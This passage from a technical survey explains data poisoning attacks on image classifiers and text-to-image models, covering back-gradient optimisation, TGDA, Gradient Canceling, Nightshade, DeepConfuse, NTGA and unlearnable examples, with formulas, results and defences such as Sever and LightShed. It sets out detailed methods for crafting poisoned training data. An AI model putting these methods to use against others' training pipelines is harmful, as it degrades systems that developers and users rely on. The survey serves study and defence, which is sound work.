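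A deep network that trains all its layers can fit a few odd examples even more easily. Turner and colleagues say this is why attacks on general accuracy had mostly worked on simpler models, because an expressive network can memorise the outliers and still do well on clean data. It also means that a defence like RONI, which rejects examples that lower accuracy, has almost no drop to detect. In *MetaPoison*, the poison had a negligible effect on overall accuracy until it reached 10% of the training set.

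The label-consistent backdoor had no visible effect on accuracy either, except when Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 training images of a class. The network then relied entirely on the trigger to recognise that class, and misclassified every ordinary test image of the class because none had the trigger.

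## Small amounts of poison against a whole network

A deep network can fit a few odd examples and still classify ordinary images well. This helps a targeted attacker stay hidden, but it hinders an availability attacker who controls only a few percent of the training data. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) points out that most availability attacks on deep networks avoid this difficulty by altering every training image. A smaller group of researchers has tried to degrade the network by adding a handful of images, without changing the rest of the training set.

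These papers usually state the amount of poison relative to the clean data. "3% poison" means three poisoned images added for every 100 clean ones, and "100% poison" means equal numbers of both.

### Tracing training backwards

The gradient attacks on linear models generally have to invert the Hessian to calculate how the trained parameters respond to the poison. For a model with $p$ parameters, this matrix has $p^2$ entries, and the time to invert it grows as $p^3$. For a network with 450,000 parameters, which is small by current standards, the matrix has about 200 billion entries and would take up roughly 800 gigabytes. There are ways to avoid storing the full matrix, but the formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the gradient is exactly zero, and training a deep network that precisely takes too long.

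Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, dropped this assumption. They treated training as a fixed number $T$ of small steps,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(D \cup P, \theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The poison $P$ affects every step, and each effect carries through to the later steps. An attacker could add up all these effects with the ordinary chain rule, but she would have to store the parameters from every step. Back-gradient optimisation recovers them by running the training backwards.

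The attacker starts from the final parameters $\theta_T$. She sets $v = \nabla_\theta L(V,\theta_T)$, the gradient of the loss on clean validation data, and $d = 0$. Then she repeats three updates until she is back at the first step:

$$d \leftarrow d - \eta\,\bigl(\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L\bigr)\,v, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \eta\,\bigl(\nabla^2_\theta L\bigr)\,v, \qquad \theta_{t-1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(D \cup P,\theta_t).$$

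The vector $v$ measures how much the final validation loss would change if the parameters had been slightly different at that point in training. The vector $d$ adds up the effect of the poisoned image $x$, and at the end it is the gradient that the attacker needs. She never has to write out the Hessian, because its product with $v$ is roughly the difference between two ordinary gradients:

$$\bigl(\nabla^2_\theta L\bigr)\,v \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta + h v) - \nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{h}$$

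for a small number $h$. The third update is also approximate for plain gradient descent. The original step used the gradient at $\theta_{t-1}$, which the attacker has not recovered yet, so she uses the gradient at $\theta_t$ instead.

A short training run can give the attacker a good estimate of how moving a data point changes the fully trained model. In the earlier example of a learner that fits one number to 100 data points, moving one point by 1 moves the fully trained result by 0.01. With a step size of 0.005, the effect after $T$ steps is $0.01 \times (1 - 0.5^T)$. After five steps it is 0.0097, which is 97% of the fully trained value.

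Muñoz-González and colleagues made their poison by copying training examples, changing the labels and then optimising the inputs, so the attack is dirty-label. They first trained spam filters on 100 emails. When poison made up 15% of the training data, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a small neural network. On MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images, less than 6% poison almost doubled a linear classifier's error.

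The same method barely worked on a convolutional network, the standard type of network for images. The network had just over 450,000 parameters and learned from 1,000 images to tell apart the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisoned images raised its error slightly, but not significantly. Under the same conditions, a linear classifier's error rose from 2% to 4.3%. The poisoned digits for the convolutional network looked the same as the originals but had false labels.

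Lu, Kamath and Yu (*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, 2022) later ran the back-gradient attack on the full MNIST task with 3% poison. It lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points and took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days. They also found that the attack grew weaker as the training set grew, even when the poison stayed at 3%. Results from 100 or 1,000 training examples therefore overstate the strength of such attacks.

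An attacker can also aim for one kind of error. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to make a linear classifier read 8s as 3s. With less than 4% poison, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while most other digits were unaffected. Zhao and Lao extended this idea to deep networks in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2022). One of their attacks pushes the network to assign new images of every kind to a single class. The other ruins accuracy on one class but is designed to preserve it on the rest, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy could underestimate the damage.

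### Training a second network to make the poison

Back-gradient optimisation is slow partly because it designs one poisoned image at a time, and 3% poison on CIFAR-10 means over 1,000 images. Lu, Kamath and Yu trained a generator, a second network that takes a clean image and its label and returns a poisoned image, leaving the label unchanged. To improve the attack, they adjusted the generator's parameters, which changes all the poisoned images together.

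The attack has three stages:

1. Train the generator to reproduce its input, so that its images start out looking normal. Train the victim's network on clean data.
2. Alternate between the two networks. Change the generator to raise the victim's loss on clean validation images, then train the victim for 20 steps on the clean and poisoned images together.
3. Discard the victim's network and train a new one from scratch on the clean and poisoned images.

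For the change to the generator in the second stage, let $\phi$ be the generator's parameters and $L_{\text{train}}$ the victim's loss on the combined training set. The attacker follows the gradient

$$-\bigl(\nabla_\phi\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\bigr)\bigl(\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{train}}\bigr)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(V,\theta).$$

This is the formula from the attacks on linear models, applied to a network that is still training. To avoid inverting the Hessian, Lu and colleagues used the conjugate gradient method, which finds the product of the last two factors through successively better guesses, each requiring only one product of the Hessian with a vector. They called the attack TGDA, for "total gradient descent ascent", because the victim lowers its loss by gradient descent while the attacker raises hers by gradient ascent.

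With 3% poison, TGDA reduced a ResNet-18 network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.95% to 89.41%, more than doubling its errors. Adding images with changed labels reduced accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points, and a version of *MetaPoison* adapted to lower general accuracy reduced it by 2.05. On MNIST, TGDA reduced accuracy by 1.11 points for a convolutional network and 2.79 for a linear classifier. The attack on ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

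Lu and colleagues report that the poisoned images for neural networks looked very similar to clean ones, although the attack did not explicitly limit how much an image could change. Without the attack's first stage, the images were visibly different, and the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST dropped by 0.41 points instead of 1.11.

They also tried a simpler objective, which raises the victim's loss on the combined training set instead of on separate clean images. This increased the convolutional network's accuracy from 99.13% to 99.55%. An attacker can raise the training loss by making her own images difficult, which need not harm the network's performance on other images.

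TGDA assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the network's design and the training procedure. When the attacker used a different kind of model as a surrogate, the results on MNIST depended on which model it was. Poison designed for a linear classifier lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. Poison designed for the convolutional network lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by 3.22 points, slightly more than poison designed for the linear classifier itself.

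Other attacks use a generative adversarial network (GAN) to help keep the poison realistic. In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, an earlier GAN-based attack called pGAN lowered the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy by 0.74 points.

Zhao and Lao (2022), in *CLPA*, used a GAN for an attack designed to be clean-label. They observed that every classifier gets some ordinary images wrong. A correctly labelled photograph of a dog that a network classifies as a cat is a little like poison, because the network has a high loss on it even though nobody has tampered with it. They called such images "natural poisoned data" and trained a GAN in two phases to produce more of them, using a triplet loss, which pulls an example towards a second example and pushes it away from a third. For the ImageNet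 experiments, they started from BigGAN, an image generator that other researchers had already trained.

CLPA makes new pictures instead of slightly changing existing ones, so no pixel limit guarantees that their labels are correct. A synthetic picture labelled "dog" is correctly labelled only if a person recognises it as a dog. Zhao and Lao report that their images look plausible to people and get past a defence that searches for unusual patterns of variation in the data. They tested the attack on several networks with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The correlated outlier attack on Polygraph had used only correctly labelled samples 16 years earlier, although Zhao and Lao describe CLPA as the first clean-label attack on availability.

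### Cancelling the clean data's gradient

TGDA searches for poison and bad parameters at the same time. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) first chose parameters $\hat\theta$ that classify badly, then looked for poison that would make training stop at $\hat\theta$. Koh and colleagues had separated the two tasks in the same way for linear models.

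To find $\hat\theta$, they took a trained network and directly changed its weights in the direction that raised the loss, up to a chosen distance. A poisoner cannot normally change the weights of the victim's network, but she can change those of her own copy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the altered weights lowered accuracy by 21.69 percentage points.

As in the linear attack, the poison's gradient has to cancel the clean data's. With $\epsilon$ for the amount of poison relative to the clean data, and $L$ for the average loss on a set, the attacker minimises

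$$\tfrac12\,\bigl\lVert \nabla_\theta L(D,\hat\theta) + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(P,\hat\theta)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

She starts with randomly chosen clean images, keeps their labels and changes their pixels step by step. The parameters stay fixed throughout, so she does not have to retrain the network while designing the poison. Lu and colleagues called this attack Gradient Canceling. They compared it with TGDA and with a version of the gradient matching attack from *Witches' Brew*. These are the falls in ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points:

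| Attack | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| Gradient matching | 6.01 | 7.62 | 9.80 |
| Gradient Canceling | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |

Increasing the poison in Gradient Canceling from 3% to 100% took 33 times as many images but lowered accuracy by fewer than five more points. With 3% poison, the attack also lowered a larger network's accuracy by 13.22 points on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

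### How much poison a set of weights needs

Lu and colleagues also asked whether an attacker who designs the poison well enough can make training stop at any bad weights she chooses. For common classifiers she cannot, because below a minimum amount of poison, no set of added examples will make training stop at those weights.

The reason is easiest to see in logistic regression with two classes. Let $t = y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive if the weights $w$ give an example its labelled class and negative if they don't. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on that example, then

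$$w \cdot g = \frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}.$$

A training step tends to shrink the weights when this number is positive and grow them when it is negative. A misclassified example pushes the weights to shrink, and this push has no upper limit, so it becomes very strong when the prediction is confidently wrong. A correctly classified example pushes them to grow, but this push peaks at about 0.28, when $t$ is about 1.28, and weakens as $t$ increases further.

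Bad weights get many clean examples wrong, so the clean data usually push them to shrink. The attacker has to balance this push with examples that fit the bad weights, and each can contribute at most 0.28. If the average push from the clean data is 0.14, she needs at least $0.14/0.28 = 0.5$ poisoned examples for every clean one. Making the poison more extreme won't lower this number. In general, the threshold is

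$$\tau = \max\left(0,\; \frac{w \cdot \nabla_w L(D,w)}{0.28}\right).$$

An attacker can calculate the threshold amount of poison without training anything. Linear regression with a squared loss has no such threshold because the poison's push on the model has no limit in either direction, so any amount is enough in principle if the attacker can make it extreme enough.

Lu and colleagues calculated a threshold of 1.29 for the ResNet-18 weights that lose 21.69 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is 129 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, so poison would make up 56% of the training data. With that much poison, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 19.98 points, close to the effect of changing the weights directly.

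The figure of 1.29 comes from the formula for two classes, although CIFAR-10 has ten. Lu and colleagues used it because it predicted their experimental results better than the formula for ten classes. The minimum they proved for ten classes is roughly 0.3, about a quarter of 1.29. For a deep network, passing the threshold doesn't guarantee success, since the gradients of the earlier layers have to cancel as well.

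The threshold applies to one exact set of weights and does not limit how much accuracy an attacker can destroy. With 3% poison, far below the threshold of 1.29, Gradient Canceling still achieved almost two thirds of the damage that the chosen weights would have done. Other weights may give the same predictions and be easier to reach. If an attacker halves all the weights of a logistic regression model, its predictions stay the same but it becomes less confident. On MNIST, halving the weights lowered the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54, and the damage from 3% poison rose from 23 to 44 points.

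### When the images have to look normal

A clean-label attack must keep each image recognisable as well as keep its original label. Lu and colleagues described Gradient Canceling as clean-label because its examples are not visibly mislabelled, but the largest accuracy losses they reported depend on placing few restrictions on the pixels. With 3% poison, the attack lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 9.55 points. When they clipped the poisoned images to the range of values in the clean data, the drop was 5.87 points. Clipping is a mild requirement, because an ordinary image file cannot store pixels brighter than white or darker than black.

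In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a stricter requirement weakens the attack. Here the victim takes a feature extractor trained on unlabelled images, freezes it and trains only a linear last layer on labelled data. The attacker cannot change the extractor and can only add poison to the labelled data.

With 3% poison and no restriction on the images, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 29.54 points when the labelled data came from the dataset used to train the extractor, and by 39.35 points when it came from a different dataset. But the poisoned images looked like meaningless patterns, with pixel values much larger than normal. When Lu and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original images, the drops in accuracy shrank to 2.50 and 4.40 points.

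Every attack in the table used 3% poison. The last two rows are for a network with a frozen feature extractor, while the victims in the other rows trained every layer.

| Attack and data | Original labels kept? | Images looked normal? | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, CIFAR-10 | No | Yes, unaltered | 0.2 |
| Back-gradient, MNIST | No | Not required | 0.1 |
| TGDA, MNIST | Yes | Yes | 1.1 |
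| TGDA, CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes | 5.5 |
| Gradient Canceling, MNIST | Yes | Not required | 9.6 |
| Gradient Canceling, MNIST, clipped | Yes | Only normal pixel values required | 5.9 |
| Gradient Canceling, CIFAR-10 | Yes | Not required | 13.7 |
| Gradient Canceling, CIFAR-10, frozen extractor | Yes | No | 29.5 |
| The same with a similarity penalty | Yes | Closer to the originals | 2.5 |

Among these attacks, TGDA therefore does the most damage with normal-looking images, lowering accuracy by 5.5 points. That is a serious loss for a classifier that was 95% accurate, but the network remains usable. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they would ideally want accuracy to fall by far more than the share of poison, but TGDA's loss is less than twice that share.

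The 2024 paper tries to recover some of the lost damage by splitting the task into three stages. The attacker first picks bad weights for the last layer. Next, she finds poisoned features that would make training stop at those weights, which is fairly easy because this stage attacks a linear model. Finally, she looks for normal-looking images with those features, either by training a decoder (a network that turns features back into images) or by altering clean images until their features match, much as in feature collision. This attack did more damage than Gradient Canceling with the similarity penalty, but unrestricted Gradient Canceling remained the stronger threat to a victim with no defences.

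Defences reduce these figures further, but they can also lower accuracy themselves. Sever, which removes examples whose gradients look like outliers, reduced the loss from Gradient Canceling on the MNIST convolutional network from 9.55 to 5.55 points. With clipped images, the loss fell from 5.87 to 4.36 points. Another defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training data among many models and combines their predictions by vote, so that each poisoned example affects only one vote. Against 0.8% poison, it reduced the loss from 2.77 to 1.66 points. But with 1,200 models, accuracy without any attack was only 95.53%, compared with 99.13% for a single network, a larger drop than the attack caused without the defence.

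### Poisoning a concept

Poisoning one concept is easier than poisoning a whole model. Text-to-image models learn from enormous collections of captioned images, but only a small part of each collection shows any particular concept. A few poisoned pictures of dogs can therefore be a substantial share of all the dog pictures.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) used this fact in *Nightshade*, an attack that artists can apply to their own pictures. It extends feature collision from one target image to a whole concept. Suppose the attacker wants the model to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. She takes photographs of dogs with accurate captions and uses a text-to-image model to generate typical pictures of cats. She pairs each dog photograph $x$ with a cat picture $x_a$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

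$$\min_\delta \; \bigl\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x_a)\bigr\rVert \quad \text{subject to a limit on the visible change},$$

where $F$ is the feature extractor of an image-generation model. A person still sees a dog, and the caption is still correct. The model being trained receives the word "dog" together with the features of a cat. Nightshade uses many typical pictures of the same concept, so that the poisoned examples all teach the model the same wrong association.

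Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used text-to-image model. Poisoning "dog" also affected related prompts such as "puppy" and "husky", because the model represents their meanings in similar ways. A user therefore cannot avoid the damage by switching to a related word.

A single Nightshade attack leaves unrelated prompts mostly intact, so it is closer to a class-oriented attack than to a general availability attack. The distinction weakens when many people poison different concepts. Shan and colleagues found that a moderate number of attacks on separate concepts could damage the model's general ability to produce meaningful images. The figure of 100 pictures does not apply here, because each additional concept needs its own poison.

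Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) showed in *LightShed* that a developer can remove much of this protection before training. Nightshade is publicly available, so the developer can apply it to her own pictures to make as many poisoned examples as she needs. LightShed trains a network on such examples to output only the perturbation. If the network finds a perturbation in a new image, the developer can identify the image as poisoned and subtract the estimated perturbation. LightShed detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy. An artist who relies on a published tool therefore has to expect that developers will train detectors on its output. A later version of the tool cannot protect pictures already online unless the artist replaces them.

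## Changing every training image by solving the bilevel problem

When an attacker adds only a few percent of poison, the network still has plenty of clean images to learn from. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou slightly altered every training image, so that no clean ones remained.

In *Learning to Confuse*, the attacker is the owner of the data. An organisation might release internal data for peer assessment or academic research without wanting the recipient to build a working model from it. Someone with a surveillance camera might worry that a thief will train a classifier on the stored pictures. A conference reviewer asked why such an owner wouldn't simply release synthetic images, but a security camera has to store real ones.

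### Training a noise generator

DeepConfuse, an attack by Feng and colleagues, uses a network called the noise generator, which takes an image $x$ and returns the noise $g_\xi(x)$ to add to it. The attacker adjusts only the generator's parameters $\xi$, rather than each of the roughly 154 million numbers that make up the noise for all the CIFAR-10 training images. The generator's last layer outputs $\varepsilon\tanh(\cdot)$, which always lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so no pixel can change by more than $\varepsilon$.

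The attacker also trains a surrogate $f_\theta$, which Feng and colleagues treat as an imaginary victim. The bilevel problem is then

$$\max_\xi \sum_{(x,y)} L\bigl(f_{\theta^*(\xi)}(x),\,y\bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\xi) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+g_\xi(x)),\,y\bigr).$$

Both sums run over the same training images, with noise on the right and without it on the left.

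The obvious method is to alternate, with one step that improves the victim on noisy images and one that changes the generator to raise the victim's loss on clean images. Feng and colleagues report that neither network converges this way. A likely reason is that the training set changes after every step, whereas a real victim trains on a fixed one. They borrowed a remedy from reinforcement learning, where programs often keep a separate, slowly changing copy of a network to stabilise training. Each trial of DeepConfuse goes as follows:

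1. Start a new victim with random weights, and keep the generator fixed.
2. Train the victim on noisy images. At every step $i$, record its parameters $\theta_i$ and the images it used.
3. Return to the first recorded step. Calculate where the victim would have gone next with the generator's current noise: $\theta' = \theta_i - \alpha\nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta_i}(x+g_\xi(x)),y)$.
4. Change the generator slightly to raise the loss of $\theta'$ on the same images without noise. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the rest of the record.

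Feng and colleagues ran 500 trials. The owner then passes every image through the finished generator and releases the results.

Step 3 is a pseudo-update, because the attacker uses $\theta'$ only to find out how the noise would affect the victim and then discards it. She has to differentiate through just one training step. If that step is small, the loss on the clean images is approximately

$$L(x,\theta') \approx L(x,\theta_i) - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(x+g_\xi(x),\theta_i).$$

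The generator can influence only the last term, so it learns to minimize the dot product of the two gradients. When the product is negative, a training step that makes the victim better at classifying noisy images makes it worse at classifying clean ones. The attacker looks only one step ahead, but does so at every point in the victim's training.

Recording that path requires storing a full copy of the victim's parameters at each step. A second version of the algorithm avoids this storage and needs only one pass, because it keeps a duplicate of the generator. The victim trains on noise from the original generator, which stays fixed during the trial, and the attacker adjusts only the duplicate after each pseudo-update. The duplicate replaces the original at the end of the trial.

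### Worse than guessing

These are the average test accuracies over ten runs, with $\varepsilon$ on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Trained on clean images | Trained on noisy images | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.32% | 0.25% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.28% | 28.77% | 10% |
| Two ImageNet classes | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% | 50% |

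The CIFAR-10 limit is close to the usual 8/255, but the MNIST limit is 76/255. Noise that large is easy to see on a black background, although the digits remain legible. Accuracy on MNIST dropped suddenly once $\varepsilon$ passed 0.15, so the most striking result in the table depends on visible noise. The ImageNet test used 2,600 training photographs of bulbuls (a family of songbirds) and jellyfish but only 100 test photographs, and its result had a standard deviation of 11 points between runs.

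A classifier that had learned nothing about digits would still get about 10% of them right. A model can score as low as 0.25% only if it can tell the digits apart and has learned to label them incorrectly. With two classes, a classifier that is always wrong would be as informative as one that is always right, since a user could reverse its answers. The attack pushes the victim toward confident wrong answers because they have a higher loss than guesses.

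The effect is easy to see in a linear SVM, because its weights for each digit can be drawn as a picture. When Feng and colleagues did this, the weights learned from clean images looked like templates of the digits. The weights learned from noisy images went in the opposite direction and also relied on the corners of the image, so a real 7 would tend to lower the score for "7".

The attacker can also choose which wrong label the victim predicts for each class. If $\eta(y)$ is the label she wants for images of class $y$, she updates the generator to lower the victim's loss on clean images labelled $\eta(y)$. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. Feng and colleagues tried to make the victim classify each MNIST digit as the next one, and 9 as 0. This worked for 79.7% of test digits, and the victim classified only 1.48% correctly. After the ordinary attack, the victim classified 0.00% of test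 digits as the next digit. Random guessing would have done so about 10% of the time, so the ordinary attack's errors were systematic too.

### Noise without a picture

Feng and colleagues then gave the trained victims only the noise that the generator produced for test images, which neither network had seen in training. The victims identified the class of the missing image 95.15% of the time on MNIST, 72.98% on CIFAR-10 and 93.00% on the two ImageNet classes. The ImageNet figure is higher than the 88.5% that a cleanly trained network scored on real photographs.

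The generator receives the image but not its label, so it must have learned to recognise the class and encode it in the noise. The victim relied on this code as a shortcut, which clean images do not contain. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that even a linear model could learn to classify DeepConfuse's noise perfectly.

Such a simple pattern can mislead many kinds of learner. On MNIST, the noise also ruined networks with half or twice as many units, an SVM with a curved boundary, and a random forest, which in this case took a vote among 300 decision trees. On the colour photographs, the attack also worked against several standard image networks from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. Feng and colleagues had used none of these models to train the generator.

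### Replacing the training run with a formula

DeepConfuse still requires hundreds of training runs with one particular surrogate. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (NTGA; Yuan and Wu, 2021) replaced these runs with a formula that predicts what a network will have learned after any amount of training.

The formula depends on the neural tangent kernel. When a training step corrects a network's answer on one image, its answers on other images change too, and the kernel measures by how much. For a network with a single output $f(x;\theta)$, it is

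$$k(x_i,x_j) = \nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta).$$

A high value means that the network treats the two images as similar. In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, who introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), proved that in the limit of infinitely wide layers, it depends on the network's design but not on its starting weights, and stays constant throughout training.

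With a constant kernel, training becomes simple enough to solve exactly. Let $D$ be the training images, $Y$ their labels, $V$ a set of clean validation images, $\eta$ the size of a training step and $t$ the number of steps. For a squared-error loss, the average prediction of these infinitely wide networks on $V$ is

$$\bar f(V,t) = K_{VD}\,K_{DD}^{-1}\,\bigl(I - e^{-\eta K_{DD} t}\bigr)\,Y.$$

The matrix $K_{DD}$ contains the kernel value for every pair of training images, and $K_{VD}$ contains it for every validation image paired with every training image. The average is over all possible random starting weights.

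Suppose one training image has the label 1 and a kernel of 1 with itself, and its kernel with one validation image is 0.8. With $\eta = 0.1$, the formula gives a prediction for the validation image of $0.8 \times (1 - e^{-1})$, or about 0.51, after ten steps, and 0.8 after unlimited training. If the attacker can alter the training image so that its kernel with the validation image falls to $-0.2$, the long-run prediction also falls to $-0.2$, even though the label is still 1 and the network still fits the training image perfectly.

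NTGA does this for thousands of images at once. The attacker calculates the gradient of the validation loss with respect to all the training pixels, moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any change larger than $\varepsilon$. Yuan and Wu repeat this ten times without training a network. Mei and Zhu had also avoided the inner training run by using KKT conditions, but only for convex losses. The kernel formula avoids it for deep networks by treating them as infinitely wide.

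### Working together, and working early

The inverse of $K_{DD}$ links every training image to every other, so the attacker designs all the noise jointly. Computing this inverse for a whole dataset is too large a calculation, so Yuan and Wu split the images into blocks and solved each block separately. By varying the block size, they could measure how much the joint design matters. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network trained on clean images reached 92% accuracy. Accuracy was 90% when the noise was designed for one image at a time, 80% with blocks of 100 images, 50% with blocks of 1,000 and 40% with blocks of 4,000.

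The Return Favour Attack, from 2019, has the same weakness as the single-image blocks. It first chooses a set of bad parameters and then changes each image to suit them, without regard to the other images. In Yuan and Wu's tests, it lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by only two or three points.

The attacker also has to choose $t$, the point in training at which the noise is meant to lower accuracy. An infinite $t$ works badly because developers usually stop training when validation accuracy stops improving. A fully connected network trained on clean CIFAR-10 data scored 50%. NTGA lowered this to 21% with $t = 4{,}096$, but only to 44% with infinite $t$. Convolutional networks learn faster from images, and the best $t$ for them was around 8. A small $t$ also produces smoother noise, since networks tend to learn broad, simple patterns first. On the ImageNet photographs, only the hue visibly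 changed.

### Against a network the attacker has never seen

An owner who puts pictures online cannot know which network someone will train on them. Yuan and Wu tested this case by designing the noise with a small convolutional surrogate and then training quite different victims. For MNIST and ImageNet they used the same limits as Feng and colleagues, and for CIFAR-10 they used 8/255. Yuan and Wu report these test accuracies:

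| Victim | Clean data | DeepConfuse | NTGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 96.3% | 15.5% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91.9% | 41.1% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 92.7% | 55.0% | 37.8% |
| Two ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 92.8% | 76.4% |
| Two ImageNet classes, DenseNet-121 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 80.6% |

The NTGA column uses the value of $t$ that worked best for each dataset. An attacker without access to the victim would have to guess this value, but the guess need not be very good. With $t = 1$, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 34.7%, only slightly more than with the best value.

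Yuan and Wu give two reasons why the noise transfers so well. First, the formula describes the average of infinitely many networks, so the noise cannot depend on the particular weights of one network. Second, the loss of a wide network changes more smoothly as the training data change, which Yuan and Wu checked by measuring its curvature for networks of increasing width. This smoothness makes gradient ascent more likely to find noise that also works for a somewhat different network. They note that one large step often did nearly as well as ten small ones, which also suggests that the loss is smooth.

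NTGA is faster too. Yuan and Wu put the time for CIFAR-10 at five hours, compared with five to seven days for DeepConfuse. (The five hours presumably apply to the convolutional surrogate, since the fully connected one took 34 minutes.)

DeepConfuse did much worse in Yuan and Wu's tests than in the original paper. On MNIST, even a victim with the same design as the surrogate reached 46% accuracy, compared with 0.25% in the original paper, and accuracy on the two ImageNet classes stayed above 90%. Yuan and Wu used the original code and the same limits on the noise, but a different surrogate and, for the MNIST network, a different loss function. A data owner who relied on the original figures could therefore get much less protection than expected.

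"Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks" describes its method, NTGA, as the first clean-label attack of this kind to work without knowledge of the victim model. The paper does not count DeepConfuse, which had already transferred to unfamiliar models, because nothing in DeepConfuse's design deals with unknown weights.

### Later tests

Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, accept that claim but found that later attacks were more effective than NTGA. They trained a ResNet-50 on versions of CIFAR-10 altered by eight different attacks, and five of the other seven did more damage than NTGA. The network scored 55% with NTGA's noise and 40% with DeepConfuse's, which reverses the earlier ranking, although the DeepConfuse data came from a larger surrogate than Yuan and Wu had used. Hapuarachchi and Xiong warn that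 such rankings depend heavily on the dataset and the network, and theirs comes from a single network pretrained on other images.

They also tried adversarial training, in which the training program perturbs each image to raise the loss before the network learns from it. A VGG-19 network trained this way scored 83% on NTGA's data and 85% on DeepConfuse's, compared with about 85% on clean data, so neither attack offered any real protection. The noise is also easy to detect. Logistic regression could fit only 48% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, but it fitted 99.8% of those altered by NTGA and 99.0% of those altered by DeepConfuse. A developer who sees a linear model classify photographs almost perfectly has good reason to suspect tampering.

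Both original papers trained their victims from random weights, but developers often start from a pretrained network. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, measured how this changes the poison's effect. A ResNet-18 with all layers trainable reached 12% accuracy after training on NTGA's version of CIFAR-10. With the first two of its four main blocks pretrained and frozen, it reached 67%. Freezing the last two blocks instead gave only 15%, so the protection against the poison comes mainly from the early layers. Pretrained early layers have learned to pick out the features of natural images and pass on less of the noise.

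*When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the bilevel problem to attack pretrained networks. In its method, BAIT, the inner problem is again a training run on noisy images with correct labels. The outer problem, which earlier attacks used to raise the loss on clean images, now adds the noise for one class to images of another and adjusts the noise until the network classifies the images by their noise and ignores the picture. For example, the network should classify a photograph of a cat with the noise for dogs as a dog. BAIT uses these mismatched images only to design the noise, and the cat images in the released data carry the noise for cats.

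BAIT uses much the same lookahead as DeepConfuse. The attacker copies the surrogate's weights, trains the copy for several steps, and uses the result to improve the noise before taking a real training step. On CIFAR-10, a pretrained ResNet-18 scored 84% with clean data, 23% with the best of six earlier attacks, and 14% with BAIT. The six did not include NTGA or DeepConfuse. A pretrained ResNet-50 scored 58% with the best of the six and 15% with BAIT. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 still scored 21% with BAIT, far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes.

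## Cheaper perturbations: error-minimising noise, adversarial examples and linear surrogates

DeepConfuse took days because it had to predict how a network trained on noisy images would perform on clean ones. From 2021, researchers found that they could skip this prediction. The newer attacks change the images by simpler rules, with objectives that omit the trained victim's loss on clean images, which is what a poisoner wants to raise. The attacker therefore has to test afterwards whether the rule lowers accuracy.

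### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to let people post photographs online without giving anyone useful training data. Their method relies on the fact that a network learns little from an image it already classifies correctly and confidently. With the usual loss for classifiers, an image pushes up the score of its labelled class with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network currently gives that class. If noise raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.01, a fiftieth of its former strength.

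They called this error-minimising noise. For $n$ training images, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr).$$

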